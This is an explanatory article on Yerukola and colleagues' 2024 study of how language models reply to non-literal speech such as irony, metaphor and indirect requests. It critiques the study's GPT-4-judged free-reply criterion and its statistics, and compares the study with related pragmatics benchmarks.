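# "Is the Pope Catholic?": Yerukola and colleagues' study of how language models reply to non-literal speech

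## Non-literal speech and the question the study asked

"Is the Pope Catholic?" is a stock English reply to a question whose answer the speaker finds obvious. A guest who says it when offered a second slice of cake means "yes, of course". A host who then answers "Yes, the Pope is Catholic" has taken the reply as a real question. People often speak indirectly like this, such as when they ask for a favour by mentioning a problem or complain by pretending to be pleased. An utterance is non-literal when what the speaker means differs from, or goes beyond, what the words mean. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words.

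People write to chatbots this way too, and a chatbot's reply can go wrong just as the host's did. Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, tested whether large language models, the systems that chatbots run on, answer what a speaker meant or only what the speaker literally said. The five open models they tried answered the intended meaning about half the time, which is roughly what guessing would give. The four authors, Akhila Yerukola, Saujas Vaduguru, Daniel Fried and Maarten Sap, wrote the paper at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute and the Allen Institute for AI. It appeared in August 2024 among the short papers of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in Bangkok. (Kim, Taylor and Kang had already used the joke in the title of a 2023 paper on implied meaning.)

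Linguists call this joke a PopeQ implicature. An implicature is a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it and that the listener must infer. George and Mamidi (2019), in *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue*, define the PopeQ kind as a well-known question that a speaker gives in reply to a yes-or-no question, to imply that both have the same answer. In their example, a mother asks whether her child can manage alone this weekend, and the child replies, "Can a duck swim, mother?" The shared answer can also be no, as when someone turns down the cake with "Is the Pope Presbyterian?" The experiment in *Does a duck have antlers?* covered both versions, and listeners applied the obvious answer to the original question. The form of the reply also changed how they judged the speaker's attitude and social skill.

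The Pope question works only on people who know the formula. Kavetska (2021), in *Factors Influencing the Comprehension of Conversational Implicatures by Native and Non-Native Speakers*, gave 161 people a multiple-choice test of implied meanings in English. Native speakers scored 100% on the Pope question. Speakers of Chinese scored 71% and speakers of South Asian languages 65%, though these groups had only seven and nineteen people. Kavetska attributes the difference to the phrase being a fixed expression that requires some acquaintance with Christianity. That makes it a good title but a rather poor test item, because a listener or a language model may have learned what the phrase means and have nothing to infer. Pope questions are not among the four kinds of speech that Yerukola and colleagues tested, so the title is best read as a label for the general problem.

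### From a broken rule to an implied meaning

The standard account of how listeners manage this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observes that conversations are to some degree cooperative. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction, and some remarks would be out of place at a given moment because they don't advance it. Grice's cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what the conversation requires at that point.

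Grice sets out four groups of more specific rules, called maxims, under this principle. Under Quantity, speakers should say as much as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or have too little evidence for. Relation has only one maxim, "Be relevant", and Grice admits that it hides problems he found exceedingly difficult. Manner concerns how speakers say things. They should be brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

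Speakers often break these rules without implying anything. A liar breaks Quality and hopes nobody notices. A person who says "my lips are sealed" openly refuses to cooperate. Two maxims can also clash, as when someone who doesn't know a friend's exact address gives only the region because a fuller answer would be a guess. Grice says a speaker flouts a maxim when they break it blatantly, could easily have kept it, and don't want to mislead. The listener then has to work out how the speaker can still be cooperating, and the answer is the implied meaning. Applied to the cake and the Pope, Grice's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

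1. The host has asked about cake and the guest has asked about the Pope's religion. On its face the guest's remark is irrelevant, so it breaks the maxim of Relation.
2. Nothing else suggests that the guest has stopped cooperating, and the guest cannot really want to know about the Pope.
3. The remark becomes relevant if the guest thinks that the two questions have the same answer, and that the answer is equally obvious in both cases.
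4. The guest knows that the host can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it. So the guest means "obviously yes".

A listener in the cake example wouldn't go through these steps consciously, and Grice doesn't require it. The listener may grasp the meaning by intuition, but it counts as a conversational implicature only if an argument could replace the intuition. That argument draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and it assumes that speaker and listener share all of these. Kavetska's participants who missed the meaning of the Pope question presumably lacked some of this background knowledge.

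The inference is also always somewhat uncertain, because a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding something, or deny having intended it. In one of George and Mamidi's dialogues, a boy asks a girl whether she has done the trigonometry and calculus problems, and she answers that she did the trigonometry problems. He will conclude that she has not done the calculus, but she could still add "and the calculus as well" without contradicting herself.

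People also misread non-literal speech. In Grice's best-known example, a reference letter for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance, from which the reader should gather that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Kavetska used a similar item, in which one teacher asks another for an opinion of a student's paper and is told that it was well typed. Fewer than half of the native speakers chose the expected reading, that the second teacher did not like the paper, so a model should not always be judged against a human score of 100%.

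### Four kinds of non-literal speech

Yerukola and colleagues took their test stories from Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. Each story is one to three sentences long and includes a remark by one of the characters. The true intention is what the speaker means to convey, and the literal intention is the wrong reading that a listener gets by taking the words at face value. The study used 85 stories, with 25 for irony and 20 for each of the other three kinds.

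Indirect speech is a request phrased as a question or a statement. For example, as Nate heads for the door, his wife gestures towards the full garbage bag and says, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the garbage with him, though her literal question is about his plans. Hu and colleagues suspected that indirect speech might be comparatively easy for language models. Novels and news reports seldom explain an indirect request, but they often then describe someone carrying it out, so a model trained on text can learn the connection.

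With irony, speakers mean the opposite of what they say. In one example, two children, Stefan and Kim, are fighting in the back of the car on a holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." Taken literally, he enjoys listening to them fight. Grice explains that when everyone present knows the speaker doesn't believe a remark, it must stand in for some related claim, most obviously its contradictory. Here the contradictory is "it is unpleasant here", but the answer that the test's writers count as correct goes slightly further. It is that the father does not want to listen to the arguing, which is a complaint and almost a request.

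In the stories about flouted maxims, a character openly breaks one of Grice's rules. In one, Leslie asks Jane over coffee about the man she saw her with last night. "The latte is unbelievable here," says Jane, who doesn't want to discuss it. A listener who took her literally would think she was recommending the coffee. Grice gives a similar example, in which a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag and another guest, after an appalled silence, remarks on the lovely summer weather. The label for this category is a little loose, because Grice treats irony and metaphor as flouted maxims too (both break Quality, since the speaker says something plainly false). Jane's remark differs because it may be true and is odd only as a reply to Leslie's question.

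Metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. Andrew works for an investment company, and Bob says of it, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts." Bob means that the investors buy stocks in the hope of future profit. The literal reading is that the company has hired squirrels. To understand Bob, the listener has to find a way in which investors resemble squirrels, which requires knowledge of both. Reversing the sentence, as one would with irony, doesn't reveal his meaning, because "the investors are not squirrels" is too obvious to be worth saying.

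### From picking a meaning to writing a reply

The stories come from a battery of tests designed to find out which pragmatic abilities go together in people. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a paper on pragmatics tests for Slovene, calls the battery PragMega. According to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, Olessia Jouravlev, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, assembled its twenty tasks, some existing and many new, and Sammy Floyd later ran the second half of the study. The results appeared first as a preprint and then in a journal in December 2025, as *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*. The 776 participants each spent eight hours on the tasks, and their performance sorted into three components, one for social conventions, one for intonation and one for causal reasoning from knowledge of the world.

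Hu and colleagues had the materials before those results were published and gave seven of the written tasks to seven language models. Besides the four kinds of speech above, the tasks covered polite lies, jokes that need a punchline, and pairs of sentences that may or may not form a coherent story. Most were multiple-choice questions about what a speaker meant. In the garbage story, the options were the speaker's true intention, the literal one, and two distractors that only echo something in the scene, such as that Nate's wife wants him to bring his friends over. The researchers didn't have the models write answers, but measured the probability a model assigned to each option's number as the next piece of text and counted the item as correct if the right number was the most probable. They tested five orders of the options, in case a model tended to give one number a higher probability regardless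 of the option. For comparison, they had answers from 374 people to nearly identical questions.

All seven models are old by the standards of 2026, ranging from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The smallest did no better than chance, while the largest beat chance on almost every task and came close to human scores on some. The models were weakest on humour, irony and flouted maxims, and Hu and colleagues point out that in all of these the speaker violates listeners' expectations. Like people, the better models mostly erred by choosing the literal reading over the distractors, so they had understood the sentence but missed what the speaker meant by it.

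Hu and colleagues ran two further checks that affect how to interpret the good scores. When they removed the stories and left only the remark and the question, people and models lost accuracy in the same places, most of all on irony. This makes sense, because nobody can tell whether "it is so pleasant here" is ironic without knowing about the fighting children. When they kept the stories but scrambled the word order, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, though not on metaphor. They did not test people on the scrambled stories, but people would presumably struggle. The result suggests that the models relied partly on individual words in the story and the options, and did not always need to follow what had happened to answer correctly.

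Other tests of the period had a similar format. Hu and colleagues describe one by Ruis and colleagues, in which Esther invites Juan to a party, Juan says that he has to work, and the model must rate "no" as a more likely meaning of his answer than "yes". Here too the test supplies the candidate meanings, and the model only has to choose one.

Yerukola and colleagues argue that a model that is good at choosing the right meaning may not be good at replying, which a chatbot has to do without a list of possible meanings to choose from. For example, a model might pick "she wants Nate to take the garbage out" from a list, but still produce "Yes, I'll be back around six" when it has to speak as Nate. Hu and colleagues had themselves warned against taking their results as evidence that models would show pragmatic behaviour in applications.

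So Yerukola and colleagues turned the same stories into a free-reply test, in which the model writes what the listener says next. (They call the multiple-choice format "discriminative" and the free-reply format "generative.") They left out the polite lies as too uncooperative. The jokes and the sentence pairs couldn't be used either, because they contain no remark for a listener to answer. The new format is closer to real conversation but much harder to mark, because, unlike multiple choice, it has no answer key. Nate could agree to take out the garbage in many different ways, or just ask whether the recycling needs to go too.

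## When a reply counts as answering what was meant

Yerukola and colleagues had no answer key for judging whether a written reply answers the speaker's meaning, so their method assumes that a cooperative listener who understands a non-literal remark will reply much as if the speaker had said the same thing directly. If Nate's wife said "Please take the garbage out", Nate might answer "Sure, I'll take it now". He has understood "Are you going out?" if he gives a similar answer to it, but not if he answers as though she were only curious about his plans.

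For each story, the test uses two short imaginary conversations in direct language. The speaker states the true intention in one and the literal intention in the other, and the listener's reply in each serves as a reference. A model's reply passes if it is more similar to the reference for the true intention than to the one for the literal intention. With only two references, a model that ignored the speaker's meaning should pass about half the time by chance.

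Yerukola and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation between Annie and Kelly about their summer plans. Annie asks how many books Kelly means to read, and Kelly exaggerates and says a million. In the paper's notation, U is an utterance and I is an intention. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the speaker's turn and the listener's turn, and N, T and L stand for non-literal, true and literal.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
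|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Context | Annie and Kelly discuss the summer, and Annie asks about books |
| $U_1^N$ | Non-literal utterance | Kelly's answer about a million books |
| $I_T$ | True intention | Kelly wants to read a lot |
| $I_L$ | Literal intention | Kelly has a list of a million books |
| $U_1^T$ | Direct statement of the true intention | Kelly says plainly that she wants to read a lot |
| $U_1^L$ | Direct statement of the literal intention | Kelly says that she has compiled a list of one million books |
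| $U_2^T$ | Reference reply, true intention | "That sounds like a great plan, Kelly!" |
| $U_2^L$ | Reference reply, literal intention | "That's quite an ambitious reading list, Kelly." |
| $U_2^N$ | The model's reply to what Kelly really said | A reply that begins "Wow, that's ambitious!" |

The model's reply passes if, in the context $C$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(U_2^N, U_2^T) > \mathrm{sim}(U_2^N, U_2^L)$$

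where sim is the similarity of two replies. "Wow, that's ambitious!" is closer to the remark about the reading list than to the one about the plan, so it fails.

### Producing and marking the replies

Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice options already stated both intentions for each of the 85 stories, but not the direct conversations, so Yerukola and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write those. They gave it the story and the true intention for the true conversation, but only the literal intention for the literal one, because the story might have hinted at what the speaker really meant. If they had included the story in which Stefan and Kim were fighting in the back of the car, for example, GPT-4 might have made the father sound sarcastic when he said he was enjoying himself.

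This precaution may raise scores a little, a side effect the paper does not discuss. The true reference can include details from the story, such as the garbage bag, while the literal reference mostly can't. The models under test also saw the story, so their replies may share details with the true reference even when they don't answer the speaker's meaning.

The five models were Meta's Llama 2 chat models in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Each model received the story and the remark, with an instruction to write one short sentence as the listener, giving "a co-operative response without any non-literal language". This ban makes sense because the references are all direct. Annie could show that she understood Kelly perfectly by saying "Only a million? You're slacking", but that doesn't much resemble either reference. However, the test therefore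 leaves out the common habit of answering a joke with a joke. The instruction may also have pushed some models towards a literal reading, since it mentions non-literal language immediately after an example of it. Yerukola and colleagues don't report trying the test without it.

Yerukola and colleagues ran each model at two temperatures, 0.3 and 0.5, and averaged the results. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0, where the model always picks the most probable word, they found the replies incoherent and dull. Above 0.5, the replies became long and strayed from the story.

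GPT-4 then judged which of the two references was closer to the model's reply. It received the story, the remark, the speaker's true intention, the reply and the two references in random order. Yerukola and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to keep the verdicts stable. They did not test GPT-4 as a listener, so it never marked its own replies. It did write both references, but any preference for its own style should apply equally to each. It is more concerning that the marking prompt included the true intention but not the literal one. This might tip the verdict towards a pass when a reply fits both references about equally well.

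### Checking GPT-4's marks against people's

Because similarity is only a stand-in for whether a reply shows that the listener understood, Yerukola and colleagues put that question directly to nine students at their institution. The students were six women and three men in their twenties, all living in the United States. They saw the story, the remark, the true intention and a reply, but not the references, and answered yes or no. All the replies came from Mistral-Instruct, which Yerukola and colleagues say they picked arbitrarily.

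Any two students gave the same answer about 80% of the time. This sounds high, but two people who tossed coins would agree on half of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In one of his examples, two observers classify ten items and agree on six, yet alpha is only 0.095, because both gave the same answer to most items and would often have matched anyway.

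| Comparison | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with the students | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Embedding similarity with the students | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The last row shows another marking method that Yerukola and colleagues tried. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They computed embeddings with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and passed a reply if its embedding pointed in a direction closer to that of the true reference. This method uses neither the story nor the speaker's remark. Adding the intentions or the direct statements as context lowered its agreement with the students. Yerukola and colleagues chose GPT-4 for the rest of the study because it agreed with the students more.

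But GPT-4's advantage was only 0.03, less than the standard deviation of 0.05 in its agreement from student to student. A program that compares only the replies did almost as well as GPT-4, which was given the story and the true intention. Much of the marking may therefore depend on how similar two replies are, which is a weakness when a reply would suit either intention.

Agreement among the students was rather low by the usual standards for alpha, though Yerukola and colleagues call it good. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give Krippendorff's own guidelines, under which 0.80 is satisfactory, 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions and anything lower is poor. All three values in the table fall below that minimum. This doesn't make GPT-4 a bad judge, because it agreed with the students nearly as often as they agreed with each other, and a tenth student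 would probably not have done much better. The more likely problem is that one sentence is often too little to show whether the listener understood.

The two columns also support a rough inference that the paper does not draw. With an agreement of 0.77, and so a disagreement of 0.23, alpha is 0.54 only if the expected disagreement is about 0.5, which happens when passes and fails are about equally common. So the students probably passed roughly half of Mistral-Instruct's replies, which would mean that the low scores aren't just an artefact of GPT-4's marking. There is no such check for the other four models. If GPT-4 wrongly passed and wrongly failed replies at the same rate, a score of 50% would be unchanged but a higher one would come out too low, which matters for the scores that models reached when they were told the intention.

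### Replies that the criterion can misjudge

The criterion works well when the two intentions call for incompatible replies. If the father in the car says "Oh, it is so pleasant here", then "Sorry, Dad, we'll stop" answers his complaint and "I'm glad you're enjoying it" doesn't. The cases below are less clear. Yerukola and colleagues do not discuss them, and the verdicts are an outside critique of the criterion.

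Kelly's books are a difficult case because the same reply often fits both what she said and what she meant. "That's quite an ambitious reading list" and the model's "Wow, that's ambitious!" are both good replies to someone who wants to read a lot, and neither shows that Annie thinks the list really contains a million books. "That sounds like a great plan" would be an acceptable, if absent-minded, answer to someone who did have such a list. Exaggeration is particularly prone to this problem because the literal meaning is just a more extreme version of the true one. Kelly's remark is an illustration, and hyperbole is not one of the four categories, although the paper's sample prompts describe her as ironic. If many of the 85 pairs of references are this similar, some of the failures will not be misunderstandings.

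The problem is more serious when a speaker changes the subject to avoid a question. Jane praises the latte because she doesn't want to discuss the man from last night. If she had said so directly, Leslie might have replied "No problem, we can talk about something else", and this would be the true reference. The literal reference would be something like "I'll have to try one". But a tactful Leslie who takes the hint will also say "I'll have to try one", because Jane made the remark to get away from the topic without having to refuse. That reply would count as a failure, and to pass, Leslie would have to mention Jane's reluctance openly.

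The test asks for a cooperative reply in plain language, and "I'll have to try one" meets those instructions, since it is cooperative and contains no figure of speech. The problem is the assumption that a listener should respond to a hint as if it were a direct statement. This is reasonable for the garbage, since Nate's wife wants the same thing however she puts it. It fails when the speaker has a reason for being indirect and would like the listener to respect it. Some of the below-chance scores on flouted maxims could come from this. But a model that missed the hint entirely would also talk about the latte, and neither GPT-4 nor the students could tell that model from the tactful Leslie from that one line alone.

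Bland replies cause a different kind of error. When Bob calls the investors squirrels collecting nuts, Andrew could say "That's an interesting way to put it". This doesn't show whether he understood, and it is about equally far from both references. GPT-4 had no "neither" option, so it had to choose one. A model that gave only replies like this would score about 50% even if it never misunderstood anyone. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the model took half of the remarks literally, or that it wrote many replies that fit both meanings or neither.

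A reply can also pass too easily. A reply to the literal reading of Bob's remark would have to be about animals in the office, and hardly any model would write one, even if it failed to interpret the remark correctly. "Yes, they work hard" would probably pass, although it doesn't mention saving for the future. The criterion only compares two distances, so a reply can pass without being close to the true reference or being any good.

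### How precise a score from 85 stories can be

Even with a perfect judge, a score from 85 stories would be imprecise. If the stories are a sample of all the similar remarks that a model might meet, the usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ stories is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±11 percentage points for all 85 stories, ±20 for the 25 irony stories, and ±22 for the 20 stories in each of the other categories.

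An overall score of 50% is compatible with a long-run pass rate anywhere from 39% to 61%. Yerukola and colleagues say the models score 50–55% on average, and at that level the test can't distinguish a model that replies at random from one that answers the intended meaning three times out of five. The uncertainty is greater within a category of 20 stories, where tossing a coin for each story would get at least 14 right, or 70%, about once in 17 attempts.

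Using two temperatures doesn't change this much. It evens out some of the luck in how a model words a reply, but the stories stay the same, and a story with a badly written reference is bad at both settings. Averaging the five models has the same limitation. But when two models answer the same 85 stories, a story that is hard for both affects both scores, so the difference between the scores can be more precise than either score alone. Calculating how precise would require knowing which stories each model passed.

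*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that question-and-answer tests of language models rarely come with margins of error, and names the technical report on the Llama 3 models as a recent exception. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that standard formulas usually make the margin much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Their warning makes little difference to the calculation above, because the approximation behind the formula works fairly well near 50%. For a score of 10 out of 20, an exact method gives a range from 27% to 73%, almost the same as the formula. The warning would matter more for a category in which a model passed nearly every story.

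Hu and colleagues were not very worried about the small number of stories in their multiple-choice test, because experts had validated the materials, there were human answers to compare with, and the differences between models were large enough to show up. Only the first reason fully carries over to the free-reply test, though the experts validated only the stories and never saw the references that GPT-4 wrote later. Scores on the free-reply test cluster around 50%, which doesn't separate the models clearly.

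Yerukola and colleagues list several limits of their study. They expect that longer stories with more turns of conversation would be harder. Their stories leave out much that affects how people interpret each other, such as who has power over whom. The study covers four kinds of non-literal speech and omits others, including idioms, proverbs and culturally specific metaphors. They acknowledge that nine raters are few and that human ratings of text can be inconsistent, but still treat such ratings as the gold standard. They also warn that training a model to look for intentions might make its answers less factual.

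Yerukola and colleagues' list does not mention the lack of a human baseline. They did not ask anyone to write the listener's reply, so nobody knows how often a person would pass. We can't safely assume 100%. Hu and colleagues caution that the answers in their own test are "correct" only in a normative sense, since people vary widely in how they use and understand non-literal language, and the free-reply test adds the problem of the tactful Leslie. A baseline would be easy to collect, because volunteers could reply to the same 85 stories and GPT-4 could mark their replies with the same prompt. If the volunteers passed 95% of the time, the models would have plainly failed, but if they passed only half of the stories about flouted maxims, a model with the same score there would be replying about as people do.

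## Recognising an intention and acting on it

Yerukola and colleagues also gave the same five models the same 85 stories as a multiple-choice test, to find out whether a model that can pick out a speaker's meaning also replies to it. Hu and colleagues had offered four or five options for each story, but this version kept only the true intention and the literal one. The prompt asked what the character might be trying to convey and ended where the answer's number should go. The researchers scored the answers as Hu and colleagues had, by the probability that the model assigned to each option's number. Guessing would score 50%, the same baseline as on the free-reply test.

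The study leaves out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because this scoring method requires those probabilities. The researchers could not get them for closed models, which outsiders reach only through a company's interface. But the free-reply test needs no probabilities, so they could have run that half of the study on GPT-4, with a different judge to mark the replies. As it is, the results don't show how the best-known chatbots of the time would have replied.

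### Where the two tests disagreed

The models averaged 50–55% in free replies and did best on indirect speech. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that people often answer indirect requests in conventional ways, which a model can learn from text. Llama 2 did slightly better than Mistral and Zephyr on metaphor, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones.

The models did worst on flouted maxims, where they scored below chance. In one story, two people are discussing a bad date when one of them says, "Oh, it's such a pleasant day today." The models did not detect the attempt to change the subject. With only 20 stories, a score in the forties could be due to chance, but a much lower one would mean that the models were systematically replying to the surface topic, as a tactful listener might.

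Flouted maxims also produced the clearest difference between the tests, with the models consistently doing better when they had options to choose from. A model might pick the right reason for Jane's remark about the latte and still reply to her about coffee. However, sensible replies to flouted maxims are the most likely to fail the scoring criterion, so their scores are the least reliable in the study. For the other kinds of speech, the difference varied between models, though free replies were harder on average.

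Yerukola and colleagues suggest that multiple choice is easier because the options show the model what form the answer takes and let it compare candidates, whereas in a free reply it has to produce consistent text without letting small errors build up. The second half of this explanation seems weak for replies of one short sentence, which leave little room for errors to build up. The first half is more convincing, because a model that would never have suggested Jane's reluctance unprompted only has to identify it as plausible when it appears as an option. The question also provides a hint, since "trying to convey" suggests that the remark has more than a literal meaning.

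### Does a multiple-choice score establish competence?

The study's case against relying on multiple choice runs roughly like this.

1. A chatbot has to reply to people, so pragmatic competence includes replying to what they mean.
2. A model's score for recognising meanings doesn't predict how well it replies.
3. So a high multiple-choice score doesn't establish pragmatic competence.

A chatbot has to reply to what people say, but a program that sorts customer reviews by whether they are sarcastic only needs to recognise sarcasm. Even researchers who still use multiple choice, such as Arai and Ren (2026), accept that conversation requires a reply. Their paper, *DRInQ*, tests how well models interpret questions whose meaning depends on the situation by having them choose among five readings. For example, "Have you done your homework?" means "stop playing" when a stern father says it to a daughter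 who is gaming, but "I haven't done mine" when a panicked student says it to classmates.

Arai and Ren cite Yerukola and colleagues' view that multiple choice is inadequate, and agree that the real test is whether a model replies appropriately. They still use multiple choice because it lets them keep the question fixed while they vary the context, and because a wrong answer shows which reading the model chose, whereas a reply like "Wow, that's ambitious!" doesn't.

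The claim that recognition doesn't predict replies is more doubtful. A difference in average scores is not enough to support it, because if every model scored 20 points lower on replies than on multiple choice, the models would still rank in the same order on both. When Yerukola and colleagues had models write out the speaker's intention before replying, however, the models that got the intention right more often also replied better. Writing out an intention is not quite the same skill as choosing one from a list, but the result suggests that recognition helps. A stronger test, which the paper doesn't report, would check story by story whether a model that picks the right meaning for a remark such as Jane's also replies well to it.

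Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, did make an item-by-item comparison, on other pragmatic tasks. One task used German political questions that rest on a false assumption, as "How old is the current king of France?" does. A good reply challenges the assumption. A model had to reply to such questions and, separately, judge whether a given reply had challenged the assumption. In another task, it had to complete a sentence with the right word, such as "the" rather than "a" before "sun", and judge whether finished sentences were appropriate.

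In Sieker and Zarrieß's results, recognition predicted production for some models on some tasks, and an average over all of them would hide this. On one set of political questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o challenged the false assumption in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and only 3% of those it misjudged. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, did better where its judgement was wrong, challenging the assumption in 22% of those cases and 6% of the ones it judged correctly. GPT-4o showed the same reversal on the word task, choosing the right word in 64% of the cases it judged correctly and 100% of those it misjudged. Many of the 14 models judged better than they produced, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time and were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. Sieker and Zarrieß warn that their findings may not extend to implicature, and filling in one word is very different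 from holding a conversation.

### Inferring a fact and using it

Replying to Jane involves at least two steps that multiple choice leaves out. The model has to use what it has inferred and put a reply into words. If models fail at the first step, giving them replies to choose from wouldn't help.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can use an inference separately from whether they can make it. It studies theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50%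 right.

GPT-5 got 98.5% right on what the characters knew, but only 64.4% on what they would do and 40.0% on whether that behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3% on the same questions. Its last score is far below chance, which means it regularly judged people like Mary unreasonable for ignoring something they couldn't have known. The best score on the last question was 65.8%, from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

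Gu and colleagues then put each model's own answer about what the character knew into the prompt for the later questions. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. Evidently the model could work out what Mary knew but hadn't used this in its later answers. Llama-3.1-405B also improved on behaviour, but reached only 26% on judgement even with the reminder.

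Since every question in SimpleToM is multiple choice, free-form writing cannot explain these failures. They support the idea that recognising something and acting on it are separate abilities, but they weaken Yerukola and colleagues' explanation for the gap they found. Some of the models' trouble with Jane may come from failing to use the inference, and the models might do badly even if they only had to choose between two replies. The study didn't test this, although the two reference replies for each story could have served as the options.

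West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, seem to have found the opposite, that models are better at producing good answers than at recognising them. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including three of dialogue. To test generation, crowd workers judged whether answers written by the models and by people were correct. To test selection, the models and people chose the right answer from a set of candidates. At least one model beat people at generating but did worse than them at selecting on 10 of the datasets, and both models did so on seven.

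The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Yerukola and colleagues compare a model's replies with the same model's choices, while West and colleagues compare each with human performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model replies well to 60% of non-literal remarks and recognises the meaning of 80%, while people manage 55% and 95%. The model is then worse at replying than at recognising, but it is still better than people at replying and worse than them at recognising. Only a human baseline on the free-reply test could show whether this is the case. The findings also depend on what counts as a good reply. West and colleagues could count a dialogue reply as correct because it is coherent, even if it doesn't respond to an implied meaning.

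West and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores depend heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both conditions. A high score may therefore only mean that the wrong options were easy to rule out, which is a separate problem from whether the model can reply well.

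It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that a high multiple-choice score doesn't establish competence. This requires only that recognition sometimes fails to predict replies, not that it never predicts them. But it doesn't show that a model with a high score lacks competence, and a poor reply doesn't prove that the model missed the meaning. Arai and Ren treat multiple choice as a minimum threshold, which seems reasonable. Even this use has exceptions. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose words that they then misjudged.

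### Newer models on the same kinds of speech

The five models in the study are now far behind the best ones. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, published a test that shows how much multiple-choice scores have risen. It has 943 items each in English and Mandarin Chinese. One part takes its English stories from PragMega, so it probably includes most or all of the 85 that Yerukola and colleagues used. That part restores the full set of options, which lowers the chance level to 25% for most kinds of speech (four options) and 20% for metaphor (five options).

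Another part uses television dialogue, and the English items come from *The Big Bang Theory*. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and replaced the characters' names to make models less likely to recognise the source. In one item, Mark says he is ready to go home, Tom replies that he has only just arrived, and Mark says, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can now take him home. The literal option is that Mark is pleased by the coincidence.

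For five of the eight models, the table gives the percentage of English items each answered correctly, averaged over three prompt wordings. Ten native speakers at the University of Cambridge answered the television items.

| | Indirect speech | Irony | Flouted maxims | Metaphor | Irony (television) | Flouted maxims (television) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 87 |
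| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 77 | 73 | 85 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 65 | 75 | 78 | 48 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75 | 53 | 43 | 65 | 35 | 40 |
| Native speakers | – | – | – | – | 85 | 79 |

Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash gets almost everything right on the written stories, even though Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning. The English stories have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. But Gemini also scored between 90% and 100% on Chinese versions that the researchers adapted for this test, so memorised English text is unlikely to explain much of its success. Llama-3-8B, which is close in size to the smaller models of the 2024 study, scored from 43% to 75%, so a small model can still misread many of these remarks.

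Cao and colleagues found that every model did worse on television dialogue than on the written stories when scores were averaged across humour, irony and flouted maxims, although DeepSeek did slightly better on irony alone. They suggest that in longer dialogue models must combine information from several turns and rely more on implicit social cues. Gemini still beat the native speakers on all three kinds in English. The comparison group was small, with ten people from one university, but the general claim that models understand implied meaning less well than people do can no longer be defended for multiple-choice questions in English.

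The models' mistakes on television dialogue were also more often literal than people's. On English flouted maxims, the literal option accounted for 65% of the models' errors and 60% of the native speakers'. On irony, the figures were 54% and 45%. These differences are small, and the native speakers made only about 40 errors on the maxims and 30 on the irony, so the English results alone are weak evidence. In Chinese, the gap on irony was much larger, at 76% for the models and 15% for the native speakers. Cao and colleagues pooled the errors of all eight models, so these figures mainly reflect the weaker models, which made most of the mistakes, and are little help in understanding Gemini's errors.

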